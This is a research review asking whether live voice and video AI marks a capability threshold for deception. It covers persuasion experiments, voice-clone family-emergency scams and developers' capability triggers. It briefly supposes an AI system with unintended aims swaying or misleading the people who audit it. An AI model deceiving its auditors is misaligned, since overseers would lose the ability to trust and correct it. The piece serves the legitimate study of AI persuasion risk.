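# Real-time interaction as a capability threshold for AI deception

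## What real-time interaction is and how it could bear on deception

Real-time interaction is an exchange, such as a phone call, in which each side responds within the time people expect in speech, well under a second or two. AI systems can now do this too. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcription step, and a full-duplex model can listen while it talks. Typed chat with an AI is also interactive, because the replies depend on what the person wrote, but it isn't real-time in this sense, because there is no voice and few people mind waiting ten seconds for a reply.

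Most experiments on AI and persuasion have used typed chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this is true of their own study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Live speech could matter for both kinds of deceiver that they say worry people. One is a human who uses AI to run scams or spread disinformation. The other is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, which might sway the people whose job is to audit it.

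### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not. A fitness coach persuades a client to go to the gym by showing them sound evidence that exercise improves health. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, as when the coach gets the client to the gym by shaming them about their body. Deception is causing a false belief on purpose, as when the coach invents an alarming test result. The first two cases adapt an example from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to show that the same person often uses both methods at once.

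In their scheme, manipulation is a kind of persuasion, and deception is a kind of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same classification. Body-shaming therefore counts as manipulation even if it leaves the client with no false beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Nagging and guilt trips are difficult to explain if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, since they are hard for the target to miss. This matters for live speech because someone on a call may know that the caller is pressuring them and still give in.

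Causing a false belief about who or what is speaking also counts as deception. A machine that passes for a human, or a stranger who passes for someone's nephew, can deceive even if everything else they say is true.

### From static output to live video

Ways of reaching a person form a rough scale. The lowest level is static output, meaning a fixed text, recording or video that does not respond to the recipient. The next levels are typed chat, live speech and live video, in that order.

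*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares media like these as part of a study of how people make sure they have understood each other. The writer of an email can revise it in private before sending it, and the recipient can reread it. In typed chat, messages arrive in order, at roughly the moment they are written, and stay on the screen. The telephone adds sound, and video adds sight as well. Both let people talk at the same time, but speech fades, and a speaker who makes a mistake usually has to correct it while the other person is listening.

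Four properties that change along the ladder bear on deception. Adaptation means responding to what the particular person says. Latency is the delay between one side finishing and the other starting to reply. Throughput is how much content a speaker or writer delivers per minute. Apparent identity is who the speaker seems to be, judged here mainly by voice or face.

| | Adaptation | Latency | Throughput from an AI | Apparent identity |
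|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static output | None | Does not apply | Limited by reading or playback speed | A name; a voice or face if recorded |
| Typed chat | Yes | Seconds or minutes are acceptable | Limited by reading speed | A name and a writing style |
| Live speech | Yes | Well under a second or two | Limited by speaking speed | A voice |
| Live video | Yes | Well under a second or two | Limited by speaking speed | A voice and a face |

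Several of these change together between an email and a phone call, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another. For instance, El-Sayed and colleagues write that back-and-forth exchange lets a system adjust its manipulation "in real time". But their paper is about text, and they describe adaptation, which typed chat already has.

Researchers can study these properties separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a typed conversation with a 200-word message that an AI had written in advance. The conversation added adaptation without voice, but a conversation also runs longer than 200 words. The 2026 experiments tested speed and length. Without limits on either, the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average. Elite debaters, all of them at least semifinalists in a major international competition,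 took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length, while it still adapted to each person. Because they changed latency and throughput together, the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered.

Switching from typing to live speech increases the number of words a human can deliver in a given time but reduces the number an AI can. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at about 150. At that speed, the AI's 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say aloud.

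Apparent identity and real-time interaction can vary independently. One member of the public, commenting on a fraud alert, described a voicemail that seemed to come from a friend in trouble in Mexico. The voice was convincing, but the recording could not respond, and the friend turned out to be safe at work. By contrast, a live voice assistant that announces itself as an AI responds quickly and adapts to the conversation without pretending to be anyone else.

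The properties affect one another. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened the AI's messages, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 0–100 scale. In typed chat, a long reply that arrives instantly probably reveals that the sender is a machine, whereas in speech one would expect slow replies to reveal it.

### One false request, three ways

In one familiar fraud, someone pretends to be a relative in trouble who needs money. Montgomery County's *Family member kidnapped or in distress scam*, a local-government warning from Maryland, covers email and phone versions. *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, lists what the requests have in common. The matter is always urgent, the caller may ask for secrecy, and the scam depends on the target paying before checking.

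A deceiver who emails the request can polish it in private and repeat it with almost no effort, but can't respond to the target's doubts as they arise. The target has time to reread the message, show it to someone else or call the relative, and the deceiver isn't there to talk them out of it.

In a typed chat, the deceiver can adapt the same request to the target's answers. The deceiver learns what the target already believes and which doubts need an answer, and can keep the target occupied while the worry is fresh. But the target can now ask questions, and the deceiver could make a mistake in any answer. The chat also leaves a written record, and no one has to explain a pause of several minutes to check something.

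A phone call lets a deceiver imitate a relative's voice. The FTC warned in a 2023 alert that a short audio clip, perhaps from something the relative posted online, is enough to clone it. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) cites a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion and who says a familiar voice lowers people's defences. A call also leaves the target less time to think. Clark and Brennan point out that listeners read meaning into even brief delays in speech, so a target who goes quiet to think may feel obliged to explain the silence.

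The caller is under the same pressure, because they have to answer unexpected questions at once and cannot take anything back. Another commenter on the FTC's alert described asking such a caller when they had last spoken to Grandma. The caller said two weeks ago, but Grandma had been dead for a few years. The target can also hang up and call the relative on a number they already know, which is the FTC's main advice. Live video would give the deceiver a face to exploit, but they would also have to make that face convincing.

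If a scam succeeds by phone after failing by email, researchers cannot tell why from the victim's account, because the caller adapted, replied quickly and sounded like family all at once.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers need controlled experiments to find out which property caused the effect. Most of these experiments follow a design that Google DeepMind (2026) shows in a flowchart. Researchers measure each person's attitude, randomly assign people to different conditions, then measure the attitude again. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each persuadee (the person to be persuaded) rated a UK policy on three 0–100 items before and after a conversation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

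Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The first group averages 52 after the persuasive conversation, and the control group averages 42 after the neutral one. The effect is the final gap between the groups, 10 percentage points, which excludes the 2 points the control group moved without persuasion. The comparison is valid because random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation.

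An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely they have estimated the average. The debaters in the 2026 study moved people by 8.3 points, with an interval from 6.8 to 9.7. If the interval around a difference between two conditions includes zero, the experiment has not shown that the conditions differ.

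The same persuasive effect can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single, open conversation with an AI persuader had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (a measure scaled to how widely people's answers vary). That equals 0.49 points on a five-point agreement scale, or about 12 points when the scale's four steps are converted to 0–100. Counting each answer as a vote for or against the proposal gives an effect of 21 percentage points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, by contrast, a percentage point is one penny of a £1 bonus given to charity.

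Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, as the AI did. Their results therefore measure the effect of a manipulative or one-sided chat relative to one-sided cards. The same chat would probably show a larger effect when compared with a neutral, non-political conversation, so readers cannot rank effect sizes from the two designs against each other.

All of this measures persuasion, whether honest or not. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" for that reason, and they count manipulative tactics separately. To learn whether a persuader also misled people, researchers have to check the persuader's claims. Automated tests can do some of this checking without human subjects. But in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that such tests cannot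 determine how much a model influences people, because that depends on the user, the length of contact and the setting. Gausen therefore treats randomised trials with real people as the gold standard.

### Two meanings of "capability threshold"

People use "capability threshold" for two different things. The first is a level of ability at which risk rises sharply. Live speech would be a threshold in this sense if cutting an AI's reply time from ten seconds to two barely changed losses from fraud, but cutting it from two seconds to half a second doubled them. It would not be one if losses rose steadily as replies got faster, even if the total increase was large.

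The second is an agreed trigger, a level at which a developer has promised extra tests or safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish such triggers from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate AI risks nearly that precisely, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability triggers, and then rely mainly on the triggers.

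Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a manipulation trigger of this kind, which the company labels exploratory. It applies to a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, reasonably resulting in severe harm. The definition doesn't include voice or response time.

The evidence a forecaster needs to predict whether live AI will "cross a capability threshold for deception" by some date depends on what "threshold" means. If it means a jump in risk, they need data on harm or persuasion at different speeds to look for a bend in the curve. If it means a trigger, they need to read the developer's policy, find out what the developer tests and guess what it will announce.

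Developers set triggers cautiously. Google, for example, has "alert thresholds" meant to go off before a model reaches the capability threshold itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Such announcements can come without any measured rise in harm. Risk could also jump without setting off a trigger, if no developer has written the ability responsible into a policy or thought to test for it.

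## Three views on whether live ability is a threshold

Writers on AI deception give three main answers to whether live conversation would bring a jump in risk. The threshold view is that it would, because live contact makes some deceptions possible and others much easier. The information view is that conversation matters, but typed chat already supplies most of what makes it persuasive. The reach view is that live contact and conversation both matter less than how many people an AI reaches and what it costs to reach them. Most of these writers were addressing a slightly different subject, such as elections or typed chat, and few of them use the word "threshold".

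### The threshold view

The case for a threshold has four premises:

1. A persuader in conversation can notice resistance and change approach.
2. Some deceptions only work live, such as a call from a "relative" who answers questions, a job interview or a video meeting.
3. People take a natural voice and natural timing as proof that they are dealing with a human.
4. Live fraud has needed a human for every call, which has kept it small, and AI removes that limit.

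If all four are true, harm should rise sharply when AI becomes able to converse like a person.

Louis Rosenberg, a technologist at the company Unanimous AI, makes the fullest argument about resistance in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023). He describes a loop in which a system tries to influence someone, senses how they react, adjusts its tactics and tries again. He compares this to a thermostat, which measures a house's temperature and turns the heat up or down until it matches the setting. The person takes the place of the house, and the setting is whatever a sponsor or a government wants them to believe or do. Good salespeople already work this way. Rosenberg likens influence campaigns on social media to "buckshot" fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles".

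Typed chat can already run this loop, but live contact would improve the sensing and speed up the repetition. A voice call adds sighs and hesitations to the words a person chooses to send, and video adds facial expressions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' typed experiments on policy issues, the median conversation had 6 exchanges in 14 minutes, or about one adjustment every two minutes, while two people on the phone may swap turns several times a minute. A full-duplex model could even change course mid-sentence when the listener starts to object.

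Rosenberg anticipated three objections in 2023. The first was that chatbots were safe because they used text, and Rosenberg replied that the industry was already moving to voice and lifelike faces. The second was that human salespeople read emotions too. Rosenberg answered that AI can pick up signals people miss, such as very brief facial expressions and changes in blood flow to the face. The third was that machines might not be skilful enough. Rosenberg replied that developers could train them on sales tactics and psychology, and that DeepMind's DeepNash had already learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego. However, the research Rosenberg cites on faces is about detecting emotion, and a system could detect someone's irritation perfectly without being able to say anything convincing to them.

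Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, extends the argument to smart glasses and lists seven advantages an AI agent would have over the person it talks to. Only two clearly depend on live contact. The agent could read emotions from a voice and face while its own expressions revealed nothing, and it could choose facts that the listener couldn't check during the conversation. The other five would also help in typed chat: personal data about the target, a memory of which tactics worked on them, training in persuasion, better reasoning, and people's tendency to defer to experts. So even if Rosenberg is right about the danger, much of it would have existed before AI could speak with people live.

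The claim that some deceptions only work live is easier to defend. A fake job candidate has to answer follow-up questions on the spot, and a recording of a fake finance director fails as soon as someone in the meeting asks it a question. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, recalls an impostor who used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress in 2025. The impostor left voicemails, and Croucher expects the next one to hold a conversation. But Croucher also notes that prank callers have fooled political leaders many times. AI would make a kind of deception that already existed available to people who can't imitate the voice themselves.

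Croucher's main point is that people stand to lose a cue they have relied on for decades, which is that a robotic voice on the phone means no human is on the line. Croucher wrote the article in response to Dessa, a speech model from Block that laughs mid-sentence and listens while it talks. The FBI advises people to listen for tone and word choice to spot a cloned voice, and that advice relies on the same kind of cue.

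A version of this worry is at least two years older. OpenAI began rolling out a more natural voice mode for ChatGPT on 30 July 2024. A week later, in *AI Voice Tools Enter a New Era of Risk*, written for the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, Reddish (2024) argued that people find a source more intelligent and credible when they hear it than when they read it. Reddish thought the voice scams of the time might soon look "quaint". In October 2026, Croucher was still describing the main danger as about to happen. Anyone who holds the threshold view therefore needs to say which ability matters and when it arrived. Otherwise they can move the date whenever a more lifelike model comes out and losses don't jump.

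The argument about labour explains why better deception could cause a sudden rise in harm. Croucher takes it from a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research on why email scammers say they are from Nigeria. Answering replies takes a scammer time, so an absurd story helps by putting off everyone except the most gullible. Suppose keeping one target talking takes $20 of a caller's time, and one target in a hundred pays $1,000. The average target then brings in $10 and costs $20, so the caller would lose money on this group and leaves it alone. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to 50 cents, the whole group becomes profitable at once.

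This is also the premise most open to doubt. Herley's argument was about email, and chatbots that write text had already removed that cost before AI could speak well. Labour may not be what limits phone fraud. The caller still needs people to pick up, and has to get the money out before a bank or a relative steps in. Writing about persuasion in general, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms use authentication and verification to control who can contact whom. If obstacles like these are the limit, cheap AI callers would make many more attempts, but losses would rise much less.

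### The information view

Someone who thinks that conversation matters but liveness adds little can argue as follows:

1. AI changes minds in conversation mainly by supplying information.
2. Typed chat already lets it supply that information and respond to objections.
3. Speech slows the information down.
4. A voice or a face adds too little to make up for the loss.

It would follow that moving from typed chat to a live call leaves an AI about as persuasive as before, or somewhat less.

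Much of the support comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2025 study compared eight persuasion strategies and found that supplying information worked best. In the 2026 experiments, claim density (the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation) closely tracked how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also largely unable to tell which claims were false. If these findings are right, an AI can already deceive someone about a policy through text.

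Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much speech would reduce an AI's output. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, while the one the researchers held to a human pace wrote only about 350. An AI speaking at 150 words a minute for half of a 14-minute call would say about 1,050 words, much less than the unrestricted AI wrote but still far more than a human would type.

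The loss could be smaller than the word counts suggest. The unrestricted AI made about one claim every 50 words, and the restricted one made about one every 30. In 1,050 spoken words, an AI could make about 20 claims at the unrestricted rate or 36 at the restricted rate, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI in typed chat. It is unclear whether a listener could follow 36 spoken claims in 15 minutes.

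Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot settle why extra claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or more claims might raise the odds of including the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the last explanation is right, a live persuader could do well with fewer claims by asking a question, hearing what bothers the person and addressing it. The number of claims would then matter less in speech, which would support the threshold view.

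The same researchers cite earlier studies that found only a small advantage for political video over text, and no gain from adding attentive listening to video conversations. But they leave open whether humans would do better or worse when speaking aloud, since rapport and the speaker's standing may matter more in a courtroom or a negotiation than in a chat window.

The weakest premise is that information accounts for most of the persuasion. It has good support for opinions about UK policy, which the experiments measured, but seems weaker for fraud. A caller who pretends to be a nephew in jail makes perhaps three factual claims, and none of them would persuade anyone who didn't already believe the voice. The premise is also in doubt for political action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act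 politically, although in their own donation experiment an AI that gave concrete facts about what a gift would achieve raised more than professional fundraisers did.

The threshold and information views both assume that a conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message, which researchers haven't fully settled either. The 2025 study found that it is, but PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes another study in which interactive chats changed attitudes no more than a single generic message.

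### The reach view

The reach view starts from the audience:

1. A message has to reach someone before it can change their mind.
2. Reach varies far more from one message to another than persuasiveness does.
3. Few people will agree to a conversation with a persuader, and recruiting them costs money.
4. Fixed content can reach people without asking them to take part.

If so, a low-effort post that millions of people see may do more harm than a very persuasive conversation that few of them start.

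Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, start from the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments on AI test only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to read or chat. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that exposure varies more than persuasiveness. Content with high exposure often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If a conversation moves each person twice as far as a post does, but the post reaches a hundred times as many people, the post has fifty times the total effect.

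Getting people to talk can be difficult even with a payment. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. It reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, or about one for every 113 people reached. These conversations would match the total effect of a fixed message that all 8,253 people took in only if each one changed a person's views about 113 times as much as the message did.

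People don't take in every fixed message that appears on their screen, and the cost comparison is less one-sided. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and conventional advertising costs $100. But they assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of theirs. They also note that flooding social media with AI content might be cheaper than either.

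Several political scientists share the general outlook. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to help groups with few resources produce content, while most people continue to read little political news. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered more than AI. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that a persuasive message still has to compete for scarce attention. The best-known AI voice deception of that election year didn't need live interaction. Two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice in a recording that couldn't answer questions. Croucher reports that, according to the consultant behind the calls, they cost $150 to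 make.

Even Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They write that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion, and that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to stay.

The most questionable premise is that few people will enter a conversation. It applies to a campaign that has to recruit strangers, but whoever controls an assistant that people already talk to doesn't need to recruit them. Chen and colleagues themselves cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbots in March 2025, and they expect the risk to grow as more people use them. Answering a phone call also takes less effort than responding to an advertisement for a chatbot. The models have improved too. Chen and colleagues found theirs about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, while *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large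 Language Models* (2026) presents evidence from newer models that AI can be a powerful alternative to such advertisements.

The reach view is also about deceiving large numbers of people, each of whom matters little to the overall result. A thief who needs one finance director to approve one transfer doesn't need a large audience, and neither does an AI system trying to mislead its auditor.

### Altman's forecast of October 2023

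On 25 October 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted a forecast that each of the three camps can interpret differently. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the forecast as another warning amid growing fears about the technology.

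The post is a single sentence that doesn't specify whom an AI would have to out-persuade, or about what, and doesn't mention speech. A chatbot that beat every human persuader by typing would fulfil the forecast, so the forecast could come true even if the threshold view is wrong. It could also come true but change very few votes, if the reach view is right about how hard it is to get people to listen.

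Altman later said he was more concerned about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, in the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Accidental persuasion would need no campaign or recruiting, because it could happen in conversations that people start for other reasons. This is a problem for the reach view in particular.

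### What each view predicts

Someone could hold the threshold view about phone fraud, the information view about policy opinions and the reach view about elections without contradiction. The views conflict only when they imply different predictions about the same outcome.

Fraud losses are the hardest outcome to interpret. Total losses equal the number of people contacted, times the share who pay, times the average payment. If AI makes calls cheaper, fraudsters should contact more people, which both the threshold view and the reach view can explain. Only the threshold view also predicts that a larger share of those people will pay once AI callers respond with human timing. A jump in total losses alone would therefore not show that timing was responsible. Investigators would also need to know how many calls fraudsters made and how often they succeeded.

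A fair comparison of reply speeds also has to hold the amount of content constant.

| Observable question | Threshold view | Information view | Reach view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does chat beat a fixed message? | Yes, because chat can respond to resistance | Yes, mostly because chat supplies more information, and more relevant information | Perhaps per person, but rarely by enough to offset a smaller audience |
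| Does speech beat text? | Yes, above all when the lie is about who is speaking | Little difference, or text wins because it carries more | Whichever reaches more people for the same money has more effect |
| Do fast replies beat slow ones? | Yes, with a sharp gain in speech as delays approach human timing | Not by much, if the amount of content stays the same | Any gain per person is small beside differences in reach |
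| Do laboratory effects hold up in the field? | Yes for live deception, because a ringing phone catches people unprepared | They shrink, by about as much for speech as for typed chat | They mostly disappear, because few people start a conversation or stay in it |
| What happens to fraud losses after human-like timing arrives? | They jump, and a larger share of the people called pay | They show no jump at that point, since typed chat already gave fraudsters most of the benefit | They follow the number of people contacted and the cost of each contact |

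## Does a conversation change minds more than a fixed message?

A conversation probably does change minds more than a fixed message, at least in the minutes afterward. In the largest experiment on this question, a typed chat with an AI moved political opinions about 50% more than a short message from the same model. Two smaller studies found no clear difference. The reason for conversation's advantage is much less clear. It may come from responding to the particular person, as the threshold view holds, or mostly from supplying more information, as the information view holds.

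### The largest comparison

For their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a paid research website. Most of them chatted with an AI that tried to persuade them of a political position, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Two smaller groups instead read a single 200-word message, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for one group (1,503 people) and the newer GPT-4.5 wrote for the other (926 people). Most people in the control groups chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as cats or iPhones.

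A fixed message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points on the 0–100 scale, and one from GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.94 and 3.60 points more, respectively. The paper reports these differences as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is closer to 48% of 6.1. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

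A month later, the researchers asked people from the first experiment for their opinions again. Depending on the set of conversations, 36% or 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which the researchers present as evidence of lasting change. But the fixed message's effect lasted better. In the supplementary tables from Hackenburg and colleagues, it fell from 6.05 points to 3.00, while the effect of conversation fell from 8.80 to 3.17. Conversation's lead shrank from nearly 3 points to about 0.2. The follow-up figures are imprecise, so the true lead could still have been a point or more, but the shrinkage is unlikely to be due to chance.

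How much this matters depends on the deceiver's aim. If the same pattern holds outside the study, a campaign that wants votes next month would gain little from using chat instead of a leaflet. But a fraudster only needs the target to believe the story until the transfer goes through.

The researchers also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the AI made in the conversations. Its ratings mostly agreed with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. This share was lower when the AI was instructed to argue with facts and evidence, which was the most persuasive instruction. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

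This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use real information. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model that has to find a twentieth supporting fact is just more likely to get it wrong.

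### Two studies that found no difference

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, predicted that a conversation would change minds more than a fixed message, because having to reply should make people think. They were testing the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which holds that people who think hard about an argument can change their minds more, and for longer.

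Two experiments ran in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against whatever view each person started with. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and opinions. The rest had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. In some conversations it argued directly, and in others it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change.

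Nearly every version moved opinions 2.5 to 4 points more than messages or chats about board games did. Arguing in conversation did no better than the generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports a study conducted in Hebrew with 200 people, half of whom dealt with a bot based on GPT-4. Of those 100, 50 discussed five policy questions with the bot on Telegram, and 50 read a paragraph from it on each question. Everyone knew in advance that it was a bot. The people who chatted changed 48 of their 250 yes-or-no answers (19.2%), and the people who read changed 46 of 250 (18.4%).

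Havin and Kleinman conclude that reading was as effective as talking, but their study is too small to show this. Their published intervals imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 points in favour of reading to 16 in favour of chatting. They also counted any changed answer, in either direction. The bot's opinions were random, so it sometimes agreed with the person from the start. Some people who read a paragraph they agreed with changed their answer anyway. Every group received some form of persuasion, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed without it.

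People who chatted with the bot did become more confident in their answers, while those who read its paragraphs showed no clear increase.

### Why the results differ

| | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Argyle and colleagues | Havin and Kleinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | UK adults, about 2,400 of whom read a message | 3,681 US adults in two experiments | 200 people, 100 of them with a bot |
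| Language | English | English | Hebrew |
| Model | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with GPT-4o rewording its chat messages |
| Fixed version | One 200-word message | One message | One paragraph on each of five questions |
| Conversation | 2 to 10 turns, 9 minutes on average | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | Open-ended, covering all five questions |
| Measure | Movement on an opinion scale | Movement on an opinion scale | Share of yes-or-no answers changed |
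| Result | Conversation ahead by 2.94 and 3.60 points | No clear difference | 19.2% for chat, 18.4% for reading |

The first two studies conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect gaps larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed a 3-point advantage for conversation. But all their effects were smaller than the other study's. If conversation adds 40% or 50% to a fixed message's effect, then a message with a 3-point effect would trail a conversation by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, a gap they could easily have missed. Their result is still some evidence against an advantage, because the fixed message did slightly better in some comparisons.

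The instructions to the models may also have biased each study towards its result. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to write its fixed messages as an expert in persuading the public, but to converse like an ordinary citizen trying to persuade someone. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies for conversations but none for fixed messages. The strategies probably made only a modest difference, since some worked better than a plain instruction to persuade and others worked worse.

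Conversation length may also explain why the results differ. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept their conversations short and say that longer ones might give different results. The choice of model could matter as much. In the UK study, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, which is more than GPT-4o gained from conversation. GPT-4 may have argued less well in Hebrew, but the Hebrew study also differed in country, topics and measure, so the effect of language is harder to judge.

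The UK study deserves the most weight on the immediate effect because it is by far the largest and found the same advantage twice. There is also some support from other work, as *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) cites five other papers for the claim that multi-turn exchanges can be more effective than one-way messages.

### What the comparison isolates

A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the average conversation in the UK study lasted nine minutes, with the AI sending several messages and the person writing replies. Conversation's lead of about 3 points therefore combines the effects of adaptation, extra time, extra content and the effort of replying.

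A rough estimate from the study's figures suggests that the number of facts doesn't fully explain conversation's advantage, which is a problem for the simplest form of the information view. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and the average conversation contained 5.6 claims. Even if the fixed message had contained no claims, this would predict a lead of only 1.7 points for conversation. The estimate is shaky, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably made more claims than the average model, and the slope may not hold for fixed messages.

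Adaptation during the conversation is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. It could matter a lot even though giving the AI information about the person in advance, such as their starting opinion, added only 0.43 points. An AI without that information could learn much of it by asking, so the result measures only the benefit of having it from the start.

Conversation might also change minds by making people think harder. If so, the theory that Argyle and colleagues were testing predicts that its extra effect should have lasted, but that was the part that faded. Perhaps some people changed their answers out of politeness after nine minutes with a conversation partner, then moved back toward their earlier views once the partner was gone.

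A cleaner experiment would show each reader the AI's side of someone else's conversation, one message at a time. The reader would get as much content over as many minutes as a person talking with the AI, but the AI's messages would answer someone else's objections. None of the three studies did this, and none tested live timing.

### From opinions to actions

Those three studies measured opinions, but a fraudster wants a payment and a campaign wants votes or donations. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, frontier models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website.

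Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive chat of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, though only by about 8 pence on average.

Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments increased it by 20.6. A mixture of all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

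The researchers also found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, across 15 conditions in the first experiment and the eight strategies in the second. These are too few data points to rule out a moderate correlation, so the factual strategy's poor results are stronger evidence. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. People who already agree have less need for facts and may only need encouragement to sign.

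This weakens the information view when the deceiver wants someone to act. It doesn't show that conversation is necessary, because nobody in these experiments read a fixed appeal. The researchers warn that comparisons between conversation and static messages may not carry over from opinions to behaviour. The planning and commitment strategies barely beat the average of about 20 points for everything other than issue facts. That gives little support to the idea that conversation has a bigger advantage with behaviour, even though a leaflet can't ask for a small commitment and then build on the answer. Signing a petition also requires almost no sacrifice, so these results are a poor guide to how many people would wire their savings to a stranger.

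### Influence that hides its purpose

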